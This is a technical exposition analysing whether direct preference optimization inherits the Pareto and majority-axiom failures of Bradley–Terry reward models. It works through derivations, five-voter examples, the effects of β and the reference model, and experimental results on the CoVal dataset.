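# Whether direct preference optimization inherits the Pareto and majority failures of Bradley–Terry reward models

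## What DPO optimises and what the two axioms require

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to the human judgements. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses. DPO uses the judgements to adjust the language model's probabilities directly, without a separate reward model.

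When many people supply the judgements, some will disagree, and training has to combine their judgements into a single model. Social choice theory, the formal study of voting and collective decisions, offers axioms for assessing rules that do this. Pareto optimality requires the rule to preserve any unanimous preference. Pairwise majority consistency (the majority axiom) requires it to follow the majority preferences between pairs whenever those preferences together form a ranking. Standard explicit reward models break the majority axiom, and they can also break Pareto optimality when the reward has to be a linear function. DPO has no explicit reward model, so it is not obvious that these results carry over.

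### From comparisons to rewards

The data consist of comparisons in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The preference profile is the collection of all annotators' rankings or comparisons of the candidate responses to one prompt. Theorists often assume complete rankings, in which every annotator ranks all the candidate responses, but real datasets usually hold only a few comparisons per person.

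The Bradley–Terry model turns such data into scores. It gives each response y a positive strength u(y) and puts the probability that an annotator prefers x to y at

u(x) / (u(x) + u(y)).

The reward is the logarithm of the strength, r(y) = log u(y). The same probability in terms of rewards is σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to all rewards doesn't change it.

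To fit the model, one looks for the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. If n(x, y) is the number of times x beat y, that means maximising the log-likelihood, the sum over all ordered pairs of

n(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

If annotators split 3–2 on a single pair, the best fit sets the predicted probability to exactly 3/5, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. With three or more responses, an exact fit is usually impossible because each response has the same reward in every pair that includes it. The fit is then a compromise between pairs and can disagree with the majority on some of them.

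No best fit exists if a response has won comparisons and never lost one, because raising its reward further always improves the likelihood. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives conditions under which finite optimal rewards exist and are unique up to a constant. For Bradley–Terry, the comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of responses links any response to any other, with each response in the chain preferred at least once to the next. This is a mild condition when many people judge every pair. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) found that it held in 1,320 of the 1,399 profiles in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with four responses and about 17 annotators per profile.

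### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that RLHF already used. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model, the model as it stood before preference training. (The prompt stays fixed throughout, so the notation leaves it out.) Given a reward r, the aim is to maximise

average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

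KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The parameter β sets the strength of the penalty, so a large β keeps the model close to the reference.

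This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by a factor depending on the reward:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its largest, zero, when π equals π_r. So π_r is the optimum. Knowing the formula does not make it easy to use, since Z is a sum over every text the model could produce, and even estimating it is expensive.

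The way round this is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Any reward can therefore be recovered from the policy that is optimal for it, apart from the constant β log Z. And the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt the constant cancels. What remains involves only probabilities that a language model can compute. Put these into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with y_w for the winner of a comparison and y_l for the loser, and the DPO loss is the average over the data of

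−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the implicit reward. It measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference, not how probable the response now is. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function differs from some implicit reward only by a constant for each prompt. Writing the reward in terms of the policy therefore keeps the full expressiveness of an unrestricted reward model.

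Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight that grows when the current implicit rewards order the pair wrongly. Where annotators disagree, the steps pull in opposite directions. On a pair that splits 3–2, they balance when the implicit rewards differ by log 1.5, as in the explicit fit. This multiplies the reference model's odds between the two responses by 1.5^(1/β). If the reference model gives them equal probability and there are no other responses, the majority's favourite ends up with 60% at β = 1. In the same case at β = 0.1, the default that Holliday and colleagues cite for DPO, the factor is about 58 and the favourite gets 98%.

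This arithmetic assumes that training can set the probability of each response freely, an idealisation called the tabular setting. In a real network, training on x and y also changes the probability of responses similar to either one. Holliday and colleagues deliberately exclude this effect, so that any remaining failure must come from how the method aggregates preferences. The opposite idealisation allows only rewards of a restricted form. A linear reward, for example, scores each response by a weighted sum of a fixed list of numerical features, which can exclude most rankings before training begins. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, so it cannot produce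 the other four of the six possible orders.

### The axioms

Maximum likelihood is easy to justify when annotators are noisy observers of one underlying truth, because more data brings the estimate closer to that truth. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that this justification does not cover people who disagree because they hold different values. There may then be no common truth to estimate, so they propose asking instead whether the outcome respects the annotators' preferences.

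Pareto optimality is the weaker of the two axioms. If every annotator prefers x to y, the outcome must place x above y. This is unambiguous when annotators give complete rankings, but not when comparisons are sparse. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the axiom to any pair on which all the existing comparisons agree. Noothigattu and colleagues had considered a condition of this sort and found it too strict. Suppose a beats b a hundred times, b beats c once, c beats a once, and nobody compares anything else. Each pair has a unanimous winner, but no ranking can respect all three results. Noothigattu and colleagues instead require x to rank at least as high as y only if x wins the head-to-head count and also does better than y against every other response. Complete rankings cannot produce such a cycle of unanimous preferences, because anyone who puts x above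 y and y above z also puts x above z.

Pairwise majority consistency requires more. If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the outcome must be that ranking. For restricted reward classes, Ge and colleagues apply this requirement only when some reward in the class can produce the ranking. Often no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the axiom then places no constraint on the outcome. For example, if a third of the annotators rank x over y over z, a third y over z over x, and a third z over x over y, then the majority preferences form a cycle, with two-thirds preferring x to y, two-thirds y to z, and two-thirds z to x.

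A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by majority in head-to-head comparison. One can exist even when the majority preferences among the other responses form a cycle. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore treat Condorcet consistency, which requires only that a Condorcet winner be ranked first, as the weaker version of the majority axiom.

Voting theory also has scores that produce a complete order regardless of the majority preferences. A response's Borda score is the share of annotators who prefer it to a rival, summed over all its rivals. Its Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats by majority. A narrow win and a landslide add the same amount to the Copeland score, whereas the Borda score increases with the margin.

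### Five annotators and three responses

A small profile separates the two axioms. Three annotators rank a over b over c, and two rank b over c over a. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has the same profile with colours instead of responses.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3 | 2 |
| a against c | 3 | 2 |
| b against c | 5 | 0 |

All five annotators prefer b to c, so Pareto optimality requires only that the outcome rank b above c, wherever it places a. The majority axiom requires the full ranking a, b, c, because majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c. Response a is the Condorcet winner, and a majority of annotators also rank it first.

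The Copeland and Borda scores give different winners. Copeland gives a two points, b one and c none, matching the majority ranking. The Borda scores are 1.2 for a, 1.4 for b and 0.4 for c, so b comes first, because it gains more from its unanimous win over c than it loses from its narrow defeat by a. That result is defensible, since nobody ranks b last, while two of the five rank a last. Noothigattu and colleagues say the majority axiom is arguably not as universally desirable as Pareto optimality. Putting b first overrides a majority, but it is much easier to defend than putting c above b, which would contradict a unanimous preference.

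The profile is also strongly connected. All five annotators prefer b to c, but two prefer c to a and three prefer a to b, so a chain of preferences leads from c back to b. Bradley–Terry rewards are therefore finite and unique up to a constant, despite the unanimous preference for b over c.

### What explicit reward models get wrong

In the tabular setting with complete rankings, a Bradley–Terry reward model satisfies Pareto optimality but fails the majority axiom. Noothigattu and colleagues prove the Pareto part by showing that if a fit gave the dominated response the higher reward, swapping the two rewards would raise the likelihood, so the fit could not be the best one. In their counterexample for the majority axiom, a beats b and c by 3–2 each, and b beats c by 10–1. The fitted rewards are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c, so b ranks first. They also sampled three-response datasets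 whose majorities do form a ranking, and Bradley–Terry failed to recover that ranking in 16.6% of them. The counterexample relies on unequal numbers of comparisons, but the failure does not, since with equal numbers the fitted order is the Borda order, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If the reward is restricted to a linear function of features, Pareto optimality can fail too. Ge and colleagues prove that the best linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference, even with complete rankings, equal numbers of comparisons and annotators whose own preferences are linear. Their theorem covers Bradley–Terry and a broad family of other convex losses, and its proof uses a profile with near-duplicate responses. Nasipuri and colleagues point out an incorrect parameter value in the proof, which can be corrected without changing the theorem.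 Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, have since extended the Pareto failure to polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and to simple neural networks of fixed width.

### Rewards or probabilities

All of these theorems concern the order of the rewards. A reward model produces only rewards, so their order is the only one to test. DPO produces a language model, from which one could derive two different orders.

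A reward-level test ranks responses by their implicit rewards, which measure how much training has raised each one's probability relative to the reference model. This is the direct equivalent of testing an explicit reward model. A policy-level test ranks responses by their probabilities under the trained model, as Holliday and colleagues do when they treat the trained distribution as the outcome of a vote. This is closer to what users see. The two rankings are the same if the reference model gives every response the same probability, but real reference models are far from uniform.

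Suppose everyone prefers b to c, the implicit reward of b exceeds that of c by 1, and c is nine times as likely as b under the reference model. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of b against c by e, about 2.7, which leaves c more than three times as likely as b. DPO then passes the reward-level test but fails the policy-level test. At β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, roughly 22,000, so b becomes far more likely than c and DPO passes both tests.

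RLHF with the same penalty would also leave c ahead in the first case, because the reference probabilities appear in the same place in the optimal policy for an explicit reward. A failure in DPO's policy therefore does not alone show that DPO does worse than a reward model. Even when the implicit rewards satisfy the axioms, the trained model may not tend to write what everyone preferred. The implicit rewards and the policy's probabilities therefore have to be checked separately for the Pareto and majority failures.

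## The view that DPO inherits the failures because it fits the same model

In the tabular setting, the DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry likelihood written in different variables. Both have the same optimum, so any theorem about how unrestricted Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses also applies to DPO's implicit rewards. The implicit rewards therefore inherit both the majority failure and the guarantee that unanimous preferences are preserved.

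### The change of variables

Take any policy π that gives every response a positive probability, and assign each response the strength

u(y) = (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β.

The logarithm of this strength is the implicit reward. The DPO loss applies the logistic function to the difference between two implicit rewards, and

σ(log u(x) − log u(y)) = 1 / (1 + u(y)/u(x)) = u(x) / (u(x) + u(y)).

The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry probability that x beats y. Minimising the DPO loss over the data is therefore the same as maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the strengths u.

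One difference remains. An explicit reward model can use any positive strengths, but a policy's probabilities must add up to one, which in terms of the strengths means

sum over y of π_ref(y) · u(y)^(1/β) = 1.

This condition is harmless. Multiplying all the strengths by the same constant leaves every Bradley–Terry probability as it was, and for any set of strengths exactly one constant makes the sum equal to one. The condition picks one of many equally good solutions and rules out no pattern of reward differences. From this Holliday and colleagues derive the optimum of DPO,

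π(y) = π_ref(y) · u*(y)^(1/β) / Z,

where u* stands for the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. They also checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

RLHF arrives at the same formula when it fits a Bradley–Terry reward and then optimises against it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that the two methods produce the same policy when they use the same comparisons, reference policy and β. In this idealised setting, DPO therefore matches RLHF in final probabilities as well as rewards.

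DPO still fits the same model as explicit reward modelling when annotators disagree. Its derivation assumes a single reward behind all the comparisons, which is false in that case, but the change of variables does not depend on that assumption. Whatever the recorded wins and losses are, DPO and the explicit model maximise the same function of them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) does show that disagreement causes a different problem. It considers annotators of several types, each with its own reward and each following the Bradley–Terry model. The population as a whole need not follow any single Bradley–Terry model, and DPO then generally fails to find the policy that is optimal for the average of the types' rewards.

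### From win totals to the Borda order

The shared likelihood also determines how the rewards rank the responses. Write W(x) for the number of comparisons that x won and N(x, y) for the number of times annotators compared x with y. Since log σ(r(x) − r(y)) equals r(x) − log(e^r(x) + e^r(y)), the log-likelihood is

sum over responses of W(x) · r(x) − sum over pairs of N(x, y) · log(e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

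Setting its derivative with respect to r(x) to zero gives one balance equation for each response:

W(x) = sum over y ≠ x of N(x, y) · u(x) / (u(x) + u(y)).

The left side is the number of wins x had in the data, and the right side is the number the fitted model predicts. The model can be wrong about individual pairs, but it has to match every response's total number of wins. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that if the comparisons are strongly connected, these equations have exactly one positive solution up to a common factor, and that this solution maximises the likelihood. Holliday and colleagues restate his result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equations to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

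Now suppose that annotators compared every pair equally often, N times. Dividing the balance equation by N turns the left side into the Borda score of x. The right side becomes the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over the rivals of x. Each response has a slightly different list of rivals, because it does not compete with itself. To remove that difference, add 1/2 to both sides. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the right side then also includes the comparison of x with itself, and the equation becomes

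Borda(x) + 1/2 = f(r(x)), where f(t) = sum over all responses y of σ(t − r(y)).

Because the function f is strictly increasing and the same for every response, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Holliday and colleagues credit this result to Anderson and colleagues (2009), who proved it for complete rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated it for RLHF.

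Shirali and colleagues adapted the argument to DPO. In their version, a response's score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a response drawn at random from the distribution that supplied the dataset. They show that with enough data, DPO's implicit rewards put responses in the same order as these scores. This is the ordinary Borda order if the distribution is uniform. Otherwise, comparisons with more frequent responses count for more.

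The formula for the log-likelihood also explains why the majority failure is unavoidable for any method that maximises it. The results of the comparisons enter only through the win totals W(x). Once every pair has the same number of comparisons, it makes no difference which rival a response beat. Consider five annotators with these rankings:

- two rank b over a over c
- one ranks a over b over c
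- one ranks b over c over a
- one ranks a over c over b

Here b beats a by 3–2, and both beat c by 4–1, so the majority ranking is b, a, c. The win totals are 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c. The five-voter profile has the same totals, but its majority ranking is a, b, c. DPO must learn the same implicit rewards from both sets of rankings, so it violates the majority axiom on at least one of them.

### Solving the five-voter profile

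DPO breaks it on the five-voter profile. With five comparisons per pair, the balance equations are

6 = 5 · u(a)/(u(a) + u(b)) + 5 · u(a)/(u(a) + u(c)),

7 = 5 · u(b)/(u(a) + u(b)) + 5 · u(b)/(u(b) + u(c)),

2 = 5 · u(c)/(u(a) + u(c)) + 5 · u(c)/(u(b) + u(c)).

With u(b) fixed at 1, solving numerically gives u(a) and u(c) as about 0.737 and 0.213. The corresponding rewards are −0.305 for a, 0 for b and −1.546 for c. Response b gets the highest reward, although a is the Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* calls the same outcome counterintuitive.

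| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 42.4% |
| a against c | 60% | 77.6% |
| b against c | 100% | 82.4% |

A single scale of strengths cannot reproduce these data. If a were slightly stronger than b, and b far stronger than c, then a would beat c by a large margin, but it wins only 3–2. The best fit misses each of the three pairs by 17.6 percentage points, and the errors cancel in each response's total. For a and b, that error is large enough to reverse the winner.

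Response c, which nobody ranks first, puts b ahead of a. Without c, the only data would be the 3–2 split, and DPO would give a the higher implicit reward, by log 1.5. Shirali and colleagues construct a similar reversal with annotators who choose probabilistically. Half of their population assigns rewards of 6 and 1 to two responses, and the other half assigns 3 and 9. The second response wins 50.2% of the comparisons between them, so DPO ranks it first. Adding a third response, to which everyone assigns a reward of 2, reverses the order. The first response beats the third more often than the second does, so the scores become about 0.62 for the first and 0.55 for the second. The second response still beats the first as often as before, and it wins 63% of its comparisons with the third. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, but DPO ranks it below the first response even with unlimited data.

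Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants from the aggregate. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over those that win particular head-to-head contests. They also report the standard complaint that such a rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. Anyone who requires the majority axiom must reject DPO's order here for the same reason they must reject the explicit model's order.

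### Unanimous preferences survive

The Borda equivalence also implies that DPO satisfies Pareto optimality at the reward level when all annotators give complete rankings. Suppose everyone prefers x to y, and take any third response z. An annotator who prefers y to z must also prefer x to z, so x wins at least as many comparisons against z as y does. In the direct comparison, x always beats y. The Borda score of x therefore exceeds that of y by at least 1, and x has the higher implicit reward.

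The argument also gives a lower bound on the reward gap. With m responses, f is a sum of m logistic functions, each with slope at most 1/4, so the slope of f is at most m/4. Raising f by 1 or more therefore requires a reward difference of at least 4/m. For three responses the bound is about 1.33, and in the five-voter profile the actual gap between b and c is 1.55. The bound shrinks as the number of responses grows, so a unanimous preference among a hundred responses may produce only a small difference in reward.

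The proof requires complete rankings, because its second step could fail if an annotator compared y with z but never x with z. It also requires finite optimal rewards, which some profiles lack, and that each response's reward can be set separately, which linear reward models do not allow.

### What β and the reference cannot change

Neither β nor π_ref appears in the balance equations, so the implicit rewards depend only on the comparisons. Both still affect how those rewards translate into probabilities. In the five-voter profile, the implicit reward of b ends up 0.305 above that of a for every positive β and every reference that gives all three responses some probability. Training reaches this gap by multiplying the odds of b against a by 1.36 at β = 1 and by about 21 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, if the reference gives the three responses equal probability, a ends up with a probability of less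 than 5%.

Neither tuning β nor starting from a reference that favours a can therefore repair the majority failure in the rewards. With such a reference, a may well remain the most probable response after training, but the odds will still have shifted towards b. Holliday and colleagues state their version of the Borda result for a uniform reference because they rank responses by probability. The result does not need a uniform reference when responses are ranked by implicit reward.

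These results concern the exact optimum in an idealised setting, and real training might stop somewhere else. Holliday and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo models with DPO on profiles from CoVal. The models' probabilities for the candidate responses closely matched the formula. This is good evidence that ordinary DPO training can reach the theoretical optimum on a handful of responses, but much weaker evidence about responses and prompts outside the training data, where a network's probabilities can no longer vary independently.

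### Average welfare

The same equivalence transfers a different kind of result, about how well the trained model serves people on average. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user comparing responses x and y prefers x with probability σ(η · (utility of x − utility of y)). The parameter η, which Gölz and colleagues write as β, measures how sharply choices respond to utility and is unrelated to DPO's β. At η = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

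Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. If KL divergence from the reference policy is limited, both policies must stay within the limit. A distortion of 3 means that in the worst case the method's policy achieves a third of the available average utility.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user contributes a single comparison and there are many responses, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

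(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.5 at η = 5. In their construction, a small minority gets utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the others, while the majority gets a tiny utility from every response except that one. They choose the size of the minority so that every pair splits evenly in the comparisons. The special response has the highest average utility, but no method can tell which response it is. The cause is the shape of the logistic function. It flattens out for large differences, so a strong preference leaves a weaker trace in the data than its strength would warrant.

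Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is then strictly above the unavoidable minimum and at most the square of that minimum, which puts it between 2.5 and 6.4 at η = 5. For large η, the lower bound approaches η, twice the minimum. With a KL limit, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with η, and it is unbounded if the response pairs come from an unfavourable distribution. Because DPO and RLHF coincide in this model, all these lower bounds apply to both.

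The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and those that the reference model tends to produce. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that when the two distributions match, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to η, which is optimal up to a constant factor. But they analyse a version of RLHF that clips the rewards. DPO has no separate reward to clip, so its equivalence with ordinary RLHF does not by itself give it the same guarantee.

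High distortion and a violated axiom can each occur without the other. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries. The first group assigns rewards of 0, 1 and 4 to short, medium and long summaries, the second assigns 4, 1 and 0, and the third assigns 0, 1 and 0. The medium summary has the lowest average reward, 1 against 1.33 for each of the others. But a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to each alternative with probability 50.3%, which makes it both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. DPO agrees with the majority and ranks it first, which leaves users worse off on average than either alternative would.

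In the five-voter profile, DPO can favour the response that does more good by breaking the majority axiom. Suppose the three annotators who rank a first value a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, while the other two value b at 1, c at 0.5 and a at 0. The average utility is then 0.94 for b, which DPO favours, and 0.6 for a. If the first three instead value b at only 0.1, its average falls to 0.46, and the majority ranking would serve people better. The rankings are the same in both cases, so an axiom that refers only to rankings requires the same result in both, even though welfare depends on intensities that the rankings do not record. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for probabilistic choices. Without information about which annotator made which comparison, no algorithm can reliably learn how the responses rank by average reward.

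## The view that the reference model makes DPO a different voting rule

Holliday and colleagues treat DPO as a voting rule that takes a preference profile and a reference distribution as inputs and outputs the trained distribution. On this view, the Bradley–Terry strengths are only an intermediate step, and whether an axiom holds depends on the final probabilities. A reference can therefore hide the majority failure of the rewards, or create a Pareto failure that the rewards do not have.

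### When the reference overturns the comparisons

They call the formula for DPO's optimum the Reference-Tilted Bradley–Terry rule:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · u(y)^(1/β) / Z.

Dividing the formula for x by the formula for y removes Z. Taking logarithms then gives

log(π(x)/π(y)) = log(π_ref(x)/π_ref(y)) + log(u(x)/u(y))/β.

Suppose the comparisons put x ahead, so that u(x) exceeds u(y). The trained model still gives y the higher probability exactly when

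log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(x)) > log(u(x)/u(y))/β.

The left side is y's lead over x under the reference model, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). A lead of 1 nat means that y is about 2.7 times as probable as x, and a lead of 10 nats means about 22,000 times. The right side is the largest lead that the comparisons can overcome. Other responses affect the outcome between x and y only through their influence on the two strengths.

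In the five-voter profile, the fitted strengths are 1 for b, 0.737 for a and 0.213 for c. The table lists the trained probabilities under a uniform reference, then the lead the reference must give the weaker response in a pair to reverse their order.

| β | a | b | c | Lead over b that keeps a first | Lead over b that keeps c ahead of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.2% | 37.4% | 27.4% | 0.06 nats | 0.31 nats |
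| 1 | 37.8% | 51.3% | 10.9% | 0.31 nats | 1.55 nats |
| 0.5 | 34.2% | 62.9% | 2.9% | 0.61 nats | 3.09 nats |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 95.5% | under 0.001% | 3.05 nats | 15.5 nats |
| 0.01 | under 0.001% | over 99.9% | under 0.001% | 30.5 nats | 155 nats |

With a uniform reference, b comes first at every β, so the policy breaks the majority axiom just as the rewards do.

Now suppose the reference gives 96% to a, 3% to b and 1% to c. Response a leads b by 3.5 nats, slightly more than the comparisons can overcome at β = 0.1. Training cuts a from 96% to 60%, raises b from 3% to 40% and leaves c with almost nothing. The trained model still ranks the responses a, b, c, which is the majority ranking, so it passes the policy-level test. It passes only because the reference favored a strongly enough to outweigh the shift toward b.

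The Pareto failure arises in the same way. All five annotators prefer b to c. If the reference makes c about 8.9 million times as probable as b, a lead of 16 nats, training at β = 0.1 shrinks the ratio to 1.7, so c remains more probable. At β = 1, c remains more probable after training even if the reference makes it only five times as probable as b.

### β as an exchange rate

A reward difference of 1 nat cancels 1/β nats of reference lead, so β sets the rate of exchange between the comparisons and the reference. With only two responses, one can express the rate in votes. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived the condition for this case. If a share p of the annotators prefers x to y, the fitted strengths have the ratio p/(1 − p). Response x then overtakes a reference lead of G nats only if

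p > σ(βG).

At β = 0.1, overcoming a 3-nat lead requires 57% of the annotators, and a 20-nat lead requires 88%. At β = 1, even a 3-nat lead requires 95%.

As β falls towards zero, the comparisons outweigh any fixed reference. The trained probabilities come to follow the order of the strengths, and nearly all the probability goes to the strongest response, which is the Borda winner if every annotator gives a complete ranking. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the rule that always selects this winner the maximal Borda rule and lists Pareto efficiency and monotonicity among its properties. As β grows without bound, the trained distribution approaches the reference and the annotators' influence disappears.

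β affects the Pareto and majority axioms differently. For complete rankings of m responses, a unanimous preference produces a reward gap of at least 4/m. DPO divides this gap by β, so the trained model will favour the unanimously preferred response whenever the reference model favours the other by less than 4/(mβ) nats. With four responses, this threshold is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. A developer who knows how strongly the reference model favours the worse responses can therefore choose a β small enough to guarantee that the policy is Pareto optimal.

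No choice of β guarantees the majority axiom. Lowering β moves the policy towards the Borda order, which contradicts the majority in the five-voter profile, so the majority failure is worst at the low values of β that preserve unanimous preferences. Raising β moves the policy towards the reference order, which agrees with the majority only by chance.

### How large the gaps are in real models

How unusual a lead of 15 nats is depends on the models. Holliday and colleagues computed reference distributions for the four candidate responses to each CoVal prompt by summing the log-probabilities of each response's tokens. In the seven distributions they print as examples, the most probable response leads the second by about 3, 15, 19, 21, 22, 28 and 46 nats. The gap between the most and least probable responses is as large as 116 nats.

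Gaps of this size are less strange than they look. An average difference of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 200-token response, and longer responses usually have lower probability. The authors chose the seven examples to illustrate axiom violations, so the examples are not a random sample. The models are also base models, whereas developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning before DPO and use the resulting model as the reference. When Holliday and colleagues repeated their analysis with smoothed references that halved every gap, the violations still occurred.

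A count over the whole dataset better shows how much weight the reference model has. At β = 0.1, the rule moved at least one percentage point of probability between responses in only 154 of the 1,320 strongly connected profiles for Qwen2.5, 167 for Qwen3 and 199 for Mistral-Nemo. In the remaining 85% to 88%, the annotators' rankings left the distribution almost unchanged.

In some of those cases, the annotators and the reference must have had the same favourite. A small movement also does not rule out a change of order lower down, because training can reverse two responses with probabilities of 10^−19 and 10^−14 without moving a noticeable amount of probability. Still, with β at the usual default, the reference alone nearly determines which of the four responses is most probable in most CoVal profiles, so policy-level violations of both axioms could be common there. Holliday and colleagues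 did not count Pareto or majority violations, although the profiles, references and fitted strengths they computed would be enough to do so.

### The axioms that Holliday and colleagues did test

They also tested properties that constrain how the output changes when the input does. Monotonicity requires that the probability of x not fall when one annotator moves x up in their ranking and nothing else changes. The rule satisfies it for every β and every reference model. Noothigattu and colleagues had proved that an extra win for x never lowers its Bradley–Terry strength relative to any other response. Since the reference probabilities stay fixed, no other response's trained probability can rise relative to that of x.

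Commutativity means that training on one profile, then using the result as the reference for training on a second, gives the same outcome as training in the opposite order. DPO has this property because each stage multiplies the current probabilities by factors that depend only on that stage's profile, and the order of multiplication does not affect the product. Nash learning from human feedback, the other method in the study, lacks this property. Holliday and colleagues compare the DPO update to Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior belief and the profile as the evidence.

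The comparison is limited because training in two stages is not equivalent to training in one stage on the pooled data. Duplicating every annotator leaves the strengths unchanged, so the policy moves no further, but training twice on the same profile and resetting the reference in between moves the log-odds twice as far.

The rule fails positive involvement, which requires that adding an annotator who ranks x first must not lower the probability of x. It also fails negative involvement, the mirror image for an annotator who ranks x last. The proof uses a small profile of three annotators with these rankings:

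- a over c over b
- c over a over b
- c over b over a

The fitted strengths are about 3.14 for a, 1 for b and 9.88 for c. Adding a fourth annotator who ranks a over b over c changes them to 3, 1 and 3. Response a rises sharply relative to c, but its advantage over b shrinks from 3.14 to 3, even though the new annotator prefers a to b. This happens because the first three annotators all put c above b, so the fourth annotator's preference for b over c raises b relative to c by slightly more than a rises relative to c.

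With a uniform reference this does no harm, because a's gain on c outweighs its loss to b. But suppose the reference gives c a negligible probability, say 10^−14, and gives b a log-probability 11 nats higher than a's. Then a's gain on c adds essentially nothing to its probability, and only its loss to b matters. At β = 0.1, adding someone who ranks a first lowers the probability of a from 61% to just under 50% and makes b the most probable response.

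A rule based directly on Borda scores cannot do this. If a rule multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the response's total Borda points, an annotator who ranks x first among m responses adds m − 1 points to x and at most m − 2 to any rival, so x's lead over every rival grows, whatever the reference. Holliday and colleagues conclude that the common description of DPO as Borda voting is misleading. The two methods order the rewards the same way when annotators give complete rankings, but the sizes of the reward gaps differ, and those sizes matter when the reference is lopsided.

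### Violations in the CoVal data

The effect can be large with real rankings and reference models. In one CoVal profile, with Mistral-Nemo as the reference and β = 0.1, adding one annotator who ranks b first lowers b's probability from 87% to 27%. In another, with Qwen2.5 as the reference, adding one annotator who ranks b last raises b's probability from 7% to over 99%.

To measure how often this happens, Holliday and colleagues removed annotators one at a time. They called a profile sensitive if removing some annotator changed the probability of that annotator's unique first or last choice by at least one percentage point. They then counted the sensitive profiles in which at least one change of that size made the removed annotator's first choice more likely or their last choice less likely.

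| β | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 of 162 (1.9%) | 1 of 176 (0.6%) | 1 of 198 (0.5%) |
| 0.1 | 16 of 105 (15.2%) | 21 of 107 (19.6%) | 22 of 158 (13.9%) |
| 0.5 | 15 of 68 (22.1%) | 12 of 67 (17.9%) | 18 of 85 (21.2%) |
| 1 | 6 of 47 (12.8%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) |
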